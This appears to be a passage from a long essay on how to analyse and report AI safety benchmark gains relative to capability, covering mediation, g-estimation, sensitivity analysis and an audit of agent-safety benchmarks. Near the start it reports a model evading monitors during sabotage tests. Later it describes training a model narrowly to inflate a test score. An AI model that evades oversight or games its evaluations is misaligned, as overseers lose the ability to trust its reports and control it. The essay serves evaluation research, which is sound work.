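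OpenAI reports something similar about Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the company's checks flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It has more control over its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

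Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task, but people give it three times as many tasks and each incident does twice as much damage. The expected harm is then 0.5 × 3 × 2, or three times what it was before. A company that reported only the halved rate would badly misrepresent the risk.

Adjusting for capability doesn't solve this problem. Capability affects harm by at least two paths:

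capability → fewer mistakes → less harm

capability → harder tasks and less supervision → more harm

The adjustment removes the improvement on the first path but does not measure the second, because the safety test did not record how many tasks people would give the model or how much damage an incident would do. An analyst who cares about total harm has to estimate those quantities as well. The fall in misbehaviour should stay in the calculation, because without it the expected harm in the example would have been six times as great.

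Comparing models at equal capability can be useful. Two equally capable models can probably do similar amounts of damage, and people are likely to use them for similar work, so if one misbehaves less often, it is probably less dangerous.

### Three questions that need different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one.

| Question | Answer in the invented example | Does adjusting for capability help? |
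|---|---|---|
| How safe is this model? | 5 points safer than before | No, it hides 3 of the points |
| What did the safety work add? | 2 or 5 points | Only if the extra capability came from something else |
| Which problems will persist? | Those that don't shrink as capability grows | The link with capability is useful, but nobody needs to subtract it |

The mediator objection applies fully when the question is how safe a model is, since users get all 5 points. The test may leave out important harms, as in the argument about risk, but that is a reason to measure more outcomes.

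Two different histories can produce the same scores, and how much the safety work added depends on which one occurred. In one, the company spends more on pretraining, which adds a unit of capability and 3 safety points, and its safety team separately trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, which adds 2 points. An analyst who knows the correct slope is right to subtract the 3 points from pretraining, leaving the 2 that the safety team contributed. The extra pretraining is a confounder here because it happened alongside the safety work and raised the score by itself.

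In the other history, the safety team's method taught the model both to refuse dangerous requests and to reason better about what people need. The team therefore contributed all 5 points, but the same subtraction removes 3 of them. The company knows which history is true, but outsiders can't tell from the scores.

Sometimes a developer's release plans make the adjustment unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Testing both would show what those safeguards add, without any statistical correction for capability.

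The mediator objection is weak when the question is which problems will persist as capability grows. A researcher asking that question wants to find the problems that improve through capability, so it is useful to know that 3 of the 5 points came that way, and the researcher can use this result without treating those points as unreal. The more serious worries are that past safety training produced the correlation between capability and safety scores, or that stronger models won't follow the same pattern.

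### Prediction without a causal claim

Capability adjustment is also useful for prediction. Suppose a company is choosing a model and already knows how each candidate scored on ordinary knowledge tests. A safety benchmark is worth adding only if it helps the company predict how the models will behave in some other situation better than the knowledge scores alone would. Psychologists call this improvement in prediction incremental validity.

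Whether capability is a confounder or a mediator doesn't matter here, because the company is choosing among finished models rather than trying to change one. If capability completely determined the safety score, the result would be zero. This would mean only that the score added nothing to the prediction beyond what the company already knew from capability, and more capable models might still be safer.

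The partial correlation gives the size of the improvement. Let $R^2_C$ be the share of the variation in an outcome that capability explains in a linear regression, and $R^2_{C,S}$ the share that capability and the safety score explain together. If $\rho$ is the partial correlation between the safety score and the outcome, then

$$1 - R^2_{C,S} = (1 - R^2_C)(1 - \rho^2)$$

The safety score therefore explains a share $\rho^2$ of the variation that capability leaves unexplained. If the partial correlation is 0.5, it explains a quarter of that variation.

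### An audit of benchmarks for AI agents

Wang and colleagues made comparisons of this kind in their July 2026 audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They tested up to 22 models from nine developers to find out whether a developer could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. In R-Judge, a model decides whether recorded agent sessions are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows instructions an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful multi-step tasks. A fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, worked with only five of the models, too few for a useful comparison.

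Wang and colleagues measured capability with 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions. Controlling for it, they calculated rank partial correlations between each safety score and three outcomes: success on 40 retail tasks from the agent benchmark τ²-bench, how often a model avoided blackmail or leaks over 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, and how safely it answered 50 forbidden prompts under each of three jailbreak templates.

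| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

The R-Judge row uses the share of harmless sessions that a model recognised as harmless. With an R-Judge score that instead weights harmless and unsafe sessions equally, the +0.37 falls to +0.04.

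Capability predicted task success fairly well, and no safety score detectably improved the prediction. But with only 18 models, the study could have missed substantial effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. AgentHarm's interval for task success runs from −0.79 to +0.23, so models that are safer on that test could still be much worse at ordinary tasks.

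The only clear association is between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, which have a rank correlation of +0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for capability. The square of that correlation is 0.52, so AgentHarm ranks account for about half of the variation in jailbreak ranks that capability leaves unexplained. Capability by itself explains less than 1% of the variation in jailbreak ranks. A company worried about jailbreaks would therefore learn far more from AgentHarm than from MMLU and GPQA. How much more is uncertain, because the interval for the correlation runs from +0.17 to +0.97, which corresponds to between 3% and 94% of the unexplained variation.

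Because the two tests measure such similar behaviour, Wang and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence about safety in general. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result. When the researchers tried every possible pair of scores for them, the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78, but some pairs widened the interval enough to include zero.

Adjusting for capability makes particular sense with AgentHarm, because a model that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of 18 models and the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused most of the tasks, or it may have been bad at them. But incompetence probably doesn't explain the partial correlation of +0.72, because the correlation was still +0.67 when Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with the share of tasks each model refused.

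### When the set of models changes

Prediction doesn't require a causal diagram, but it does depend on future models resembling the ones in the study. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 among the original 21 models. It was +0.07 among the 19 models that Wang and colleagues added later, and −0.16 across all 40.

The shift could be chance, since the interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78 and the intervals for −0.44 and −0.16 both include zero. An earlier result was even less stable. The correlation between the R-Judge and AgentHarm rankings was −0.64 with seven models but +0.02 with 18. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

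Comparing models from the same developer doesn't settle how capability relates to safety. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two separately for the six developers with at least four models each. The average was −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, which they describe as near zero. For blackmail and leaks, the correlations ranged from +0.71 for Anthropic's five models to −1.00 for Mistral's four. Four models would fall in exactly the reverse order by chance one time in 24, so a result like Mistral's isn't very surprising among six developers. Capability may relate to safety differently at different developers, or most of the variation may be noise.

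### Why these correlations are not effects

Wang and colleagues say their comparisons between developers should not be read as causal. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and may miss the skills an agent needs. Each developer contributes only a few models, and some developers' models are all about equally capable. The whole study is exploratory, because the researchers planned each stage after seeing earlier results and ran each model only once per benchmark.

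The most tempting mistake would be to quote the +0.72 as if raising a model's AgentHarm score would make it resist jailbreaks. Training a model to refuse harmful requests probably improves both:

refusal training → AgentHarm score

refusal training → jailbreak resistance

A developer could instead train a model to refuse only the 44 harmful behaviours in the test. The model's AgentHarm score would rise, its resistance to jailbreaks might not change, and the score would become a worse predictor for everyone.

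The weak adjusted correlations with task success invite another misreading, that safety training costs nothing in usefulness. Suppose that safety training makes a model less capable and therefore less successful at ordinary tasks:

safety training → lower capability → lower task success

Holding capability fixed would remove this loss from the correlation, which could then be zero even if the training had made the model much less useful.

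Differences between developers are easy to misuse in the same way. Three models with nearly equal capability scores, o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions respectively, but those gaps don't measure what each developer's safety training achieved.

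## How to analyse and report safety gains without erasing them

An analyst should settle the question before deciding what to hold fixed, because each question calls for a different comparison.

| Question | Quantity wanted | Capability to hold fixed | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the new model safer for its users? | Difference in safety scores | None | The same tests on both models |
| How much safer does a method make a model? | Total effect | The base model's, before the method | Random assignment, or a comparison of equally strong base models |
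| What does the method add apart from capability? | Direct effect | The finished model's, with common causes in the regression | Sequential g-estimation |
| How much safety does extra capability bring? | Safety points per unit of capability | None, because capability is the treatment | An experiment that changes capability |
| Does the model know when it might be wrong? | A narrower safety score | None | A measure that leaves accuracy out by definition |

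### Three numbers instead of one

The easiest improvement is to publish the unadjusted safety difference, the adjusted safety difference and the capability difference together. For the hypothetical training method, these are 5 points, 2 points and one unit of capability.

Readers can use the three numbers to check the adjustment. In a linear regression, the gap between the two safety figures equals the capability difference multiplied by the slope on capability. Here the gap is 3 points for one unit of capability, so the analyst has treated each unit as worth 3 safety points. If an experiment had shown that a unit was worth closer to 1 point, readers would know that the adjustment removed too much. They could also see when a method makes models worse. The method that lowered capability by one unit would have an unadjusted difference of −1, an adjusted difference of 2 and a capability difference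 of −1, so readers would see that it wasn't a safety improvement.

Using these numbers to describe the models requires no causal assumptions. The 5 is the method's effect only if the treated and untreated models were otherwise alike, and the 2 is the direct effect only if nothing unmeasured affects both capability and safety. Since the capability scale is arbitrary, the analyst should also give the differences on the underlying benchmarks.

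The report should also say exactly how the safety score is calculated. In Wang and colleagues' audit, scoring the same models' R-Judge answers differently could reverse a result. Across the 18 models with results for all three of the audit's main benchmarks, the capability-adjusted correlation between the R-Judge score and avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.41 if the score counted only harmless sessions and −0.46 if it counted only unsafe ones.

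### Measuring capability before the treatment

A developer that plans to test a new post-training method can easily control for models' capability before treatment. It runs the capability benchmarks on the base models, applies the method to some of them, and then compares the safety of finished models whose base models were equally capable.

It is better still to train two copies of each base model, one with the method and one without. The copies start with the same capability, so the average difference within pairs estimates the total effect without a regression. This assumes that the rest of the training is identical. Two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance, so one pair is rarely enough.

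Outsiders have to compare models whose developers chose whether to use the method. They must assume that, among equally strong base models, nothing else that affects safety influenced the choice. Sometimes base capability is both a cause of safety and a collider, and then the estimate is wrong whether or not they adjust for it. Cinelli and colleagues label this case "Damned if you do, damned if you don't" and suggest setting plausible limits on how strong the unmeasured causes could be.

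### Changing capability by experiment

A developer could learn how much capability adds to safety by randomly assigning limits on reasoning. In the design Pearl describes, researchers randomise both the treatment and the mediator. The developer would therefore train copies with and without the method, then randomly give each copy a low or high reasoning limit.

Suppose the higher limit raises capability by 0.5 units and safety by 1.5 points. Dividing one by the other gives the slope:

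$$c = \frac{1.5}{0.5} = 3$$

This again attributes 3 of the method's 5 points to capability. The experiment also tests whether capability affects the safety score equally in both groups. If the higher limit added 1.5 points to the treated copies and nothing to the untreated ones, a single slope would be misleading.

The slope would be wrong if the limit also affected safety in some other way. If slower answers lowered safety by half a point, the higher limit would raise safety by only 1 point. The slope would then appear to be 2, and the analyst would estimate the direct effect as 3. The slope may also apply only to the kind of capability that longer reasoning provides. A model that has learned more chemistry has gained a different kind of capability, which may not change safety by the same amount per unit.

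### Sequential g-estimation

Without an experiment, the analyst has to estimate the slope from existing models. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, brought a method for this from biostatistics to political science. In one example, they examine how a society's past use of the plough affects women's participation in politics today, when national income may lie on the path between the two.

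Sequential g-estimation is a repaired form of residualization:

1. Regress safety on capability, the treatment and all measured common causes, and keep the slope on capability, $\hat c$.
2. Subtract the part of each model's safety score that this slope attributes to capability:

$$\tilde S_i = S_i - \hat c\, C_i$$

3. Regress $\tilde S$ on the treatment and any variables from before it. The coefficient on the treatment estimates the direct effect.

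In the running example, the slope of safety on capability is 3. Treated models average 5 on safety and 1 on capability, so subtracting 3 × 1 leaves 2. Untreated models average zero on both, so the estimated direct effect is 2. Plain residualization, which leaves the treatment out of the first step, uses a slope of 3.4 and gives an estimate of only 1.6.

An ordinary regression with the treatment and capability also gives 2 here. Sequential g-estimation earns its extra step when the treatment changes a common cause of capability and safety. Suppose the method makes models reason for longer by one unit. That adds one unit of capability, but it also costs a safety point because the models respond more slowly. The method separately adds 3 points by teaching models to refuse dangerous requests, and capability is still worth 3 points per unit. The total effect is 3 − 1 + 3, or 5 points, and the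 direct effect is 3 − 1, or 2. If reasoning length supplies half of the variation in capability within each group, the estimates are:

| Analysis | Estimated direct effect |
|---|---|
| Regression without reasoning length | 2.5 |
| Regression with reasoning length | 3 |
| Sequential g-estimation | 2 |

The regression without reasoning length gives the wrong slope on capability. Adding reasoning length corrects the slope but removes the harm from slower answers, which is part of the direct effect. Sequential g-estimation includes reasoning length in the first step, to estimate the slope, and omits it from the last step, so the estimate of the direct effect still includes that harm.

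Acharya and colleagues simulate a similar problem in *Supplemental Information for Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*. The treatment has no effect on the outcome, but an unrelated variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. Across 10,000 datasets of 500 observations each, sequential g-estimation gave an average effect of about zero. An ordinary regression that held the mediator fixed gave a clearly positive effect, about 0.35 when calculated from their settings.

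The method can also test whether a safety gain is "just capability". If the direct effect is clearly above zero, some of the gain must have come through a route other than capability. Acharya and colleagues call this a falsification test "of sorts", since it doesn't identify that route.

All of this depends on measuring the common causes of capability and safety, and of the treatment and safety. The capability score must also be accurate. If its reliability is 0.8, the method returns 2.6, the same as the ordinary regression. Confidence intervals must allow for uncertainty in the slope, and repeating all three steps on resampled data can do this. When several models come from each developer, resampling whole developers is safer than resampling individual models.

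The basic version also assumes that capability's effect doesn't depend on the common causes that the treatment changes. Zhou and Wodtke (2018) warn that this is often false in the social sciences and propose "regression-with-residuals" instead. In the example, the analyst would subtract only the part of reasoning length that the treatment predicts, then put the remainder into an ordinary regression with the treatment and capability. This also gives 2, and the regression can include a term that lets capability's effect vary with reasoning length.

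If the treatment itself changes what capability does, the analyst also has to state the level of capability at which the direct effect applies.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

The results of a regression cannot prove that it includes every common cause. A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an omitted common cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

Acharya and colleagues measure the strength of a hidden cause of capability and safety by $\rho$, the correlation it creates between the unexplained parts of the two scores. In the running example's notation, their formula becomes

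$$b = \hat b + a\,\frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_C}\,\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $\hat b$ is the estimated direct effect and $b$ is the true one. $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of capability after allowing for the treatment and the measured common causes, and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of safety after allowing for capability as well. Both are 1 in the running example.

With an estimate of 2, $b$ is zero when $\rho$ is about −0.89. The square of $\rho$ equals the hidden cause's share of the unexplained variance in capability multiplied by its share in safety, so if the two shares were equal, each would have to be 89%. The hidden cause would also have to raise capability while lowering safety, and it is hard to imagine one that strong on most tests. An even stronger one would make the direct effect negative.

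The same calculation can show that a result is fragile. In the example where better data or a more skilled team improved both scores, the regression gave a direct effect of −1 although the true effect was +2. The hidden cause also left safety with a large unexplained variance of 10. A common cause that explained only 30% of the unexplained variance in each score would bring the −1 up to zero, and a stronger one would make the estimate positive. The earlier breakdown of MMLU-Pro scores suggests that developer-specific factors could explain that much of the unexplained variance in capability. An analyst who ran this check would have good reason not to report that the method made models less safe.

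A different doubt arises when developers choose who gets the method, because a hidden cause could then affect both that choice and safety. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, describe software that summarises this risk as a "robustness value". It is the share of the leftover variation in both the treatment and the outcome that a hidden cause would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. Readers can work it out from a published regression table. If $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error, and $f^2$ is $t^2$ divided by the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of models minus the number of fitted coefficients), then

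$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right)$$

An estimate three standard errors from zero with 27 degrees of freedom has a robustness value of 43%. With 900 degrees of freedom, an estimate with the same $t$ has a value of only about 10%, because the association is weaker but a large sample has measured it precisely. This doesn't make small studies safer. In the study with 27 degrees of freedom, a hidden cause with a share of 16% would be enough to make the 95% confidence interval include zero.

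These percentages mean little without something to compare them with. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett suggest comparing a hidden cause with a measured one. For example, an analyst might argue that no hidden cause is likely to matter twice as much as the developer's identity. That argument still depends on knowledge of how companies train models.

### Leaving accuracy out by definition

An analyst can sometimes separate safety from capability before comparing models by choosing a narrower measure. The MASK benchmark does this by scoring honesty against a model's own beliefs, so that ignorance doesn't count as lying. The Brier score shows how such a separation works mathematically.

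Suppose a model answers questions and gives its confidence $q$ in each answer, and let $p(q)$ be the share of answers with that confidence that are right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\left[(p(q)-q)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\left[p(q)(1-p(q))\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

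The calibration term is zero if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, describes the refinement term as the loss from giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently, which here means giving the same confidence to right and wrong answers. This term shrinks if the model answers nearly everything correctly or if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

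Three invented models show what each part measures:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error (squared) | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 60% | Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident | 90% | Always 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Selective | 60% | 90% on half, 30% on half, both correct | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The overconfident model has the best Brier score even though it is the only one that is poorly calibrated, because its greater accuracy outweighs its calibration error. This helps explain why, in Ren and colleagues' chat models, the Brier score tracked accuracy much more closely (95.5%) than root-mean-square calibration error did (20.1%). The latter is the square root of the calibration term. Among image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. Ren and colleagues think the Brier score may still work well for comparing calibration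 techniques on a single model, where accuracy changes little.

An analyst calculates a model's calibration error from that model's answers alone, so it doesn't depend on which other models are in the study. A residual score changes whenever a new model moves the fitted line, and in a small sample one model can move it a lot. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the correlation between MMLU scores and how well models recognised harmless R-Judge sessions fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. The 20.1% correlation between calibration error and accuracy could also change with the sample, but each model's calibration error would stay the same.

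Separation by definition also avoids the mediator problem for the narrower outcome. If greater capability improves a model's judgement of its own reliability, its calibration error falls, and the whole improvement counts because the calculation doesn't subtract the part that capability predicts. The measure can also show losses. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which suggests that post-training made calibration worse.

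But calibration error leaves out things that users value. The modest and selective models are both perfectly calibrated, but only the selective model's confidence scores show users which answers to trust. The modest model could achieve perfect calibration by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Forecasters therefore want predictions to be as sharp as possible subject to calibration, as *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) puts it.

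An older, three-part version of the split recovers some of what is missing. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits it to Allan Murphy's work of 1973:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is another name for the calibration term. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.24 for any model that is right 60% of the time. Resolution measures how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for the modest model and 0.09 for the selective one. Reporting calibration error, resolution and accuracy separately would let users see all three. Resolution still depends partly on accuracy, because it can't exceed uncertainty.

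*Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the two-part split to every proper scoring rule, meaning every score on which a forecaster does best by stating its true estimate. Most safety tests have no formula for such a split, and a measure with a low capability correlation may cover only half of the task. A model that calls every R-Judge session harmless gets a perfect score for recognising harmless sessions but misses every dangerous one. The score that weights both kinds of session equally penalises this failure, but its correlation with MMLU is 0.71.

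### A model results paragraph

Medicine already has a standard for reporting mediation, *A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies*. Lee, Cashin and colleagues surveyed 19 experts in three rounds to produce its 25-item checklist and a nine-item version for studies where mediation is secondary. Researchers who follow the full checklist draw the assumed causal diagram, name the effects they want to estimate and state their assumptions. They also report estimates, with their uncertainty, of the links from treatment to mediator and from mediator to outcome, and the results of any sensitivity analysis. Lee and colleagues caution that the assumptions about the mediator can fail even in a randomised trial.

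A report on the invented method would need only a short diagram:

method → capability → safety

method → safety

The results could then fit in one paragraph. The intervals below assume an experiment with 400 small models and the variances from the running example.

> The training method raised the average safety score by 5.0 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 5.6) across 400 models, half of which were randomly assigned to receive it. It also raised the capability score by 1.0 unit (0.8 to 1.2), and we estimate that each unit added 3.0 safety points (2.9 to 3.1). About 3.0 points of the gain (2.4 to 3.6) therefore came through capability, and 2.0 points (1.8 to 2.2) came by other routes. Random assignment supports the estimate of the total gain, but the split also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both capability and safety, that capability adds the same amount to safety with and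 without the method, and that the capability score has little measurement error. A hidden factor would have to raise capability, lower safety and explain about 89% of the unexplained variance in each to reduce the 2.0 points to zero. The full 5.0 points is the best estimate of how much safer the method makes a model on this test.
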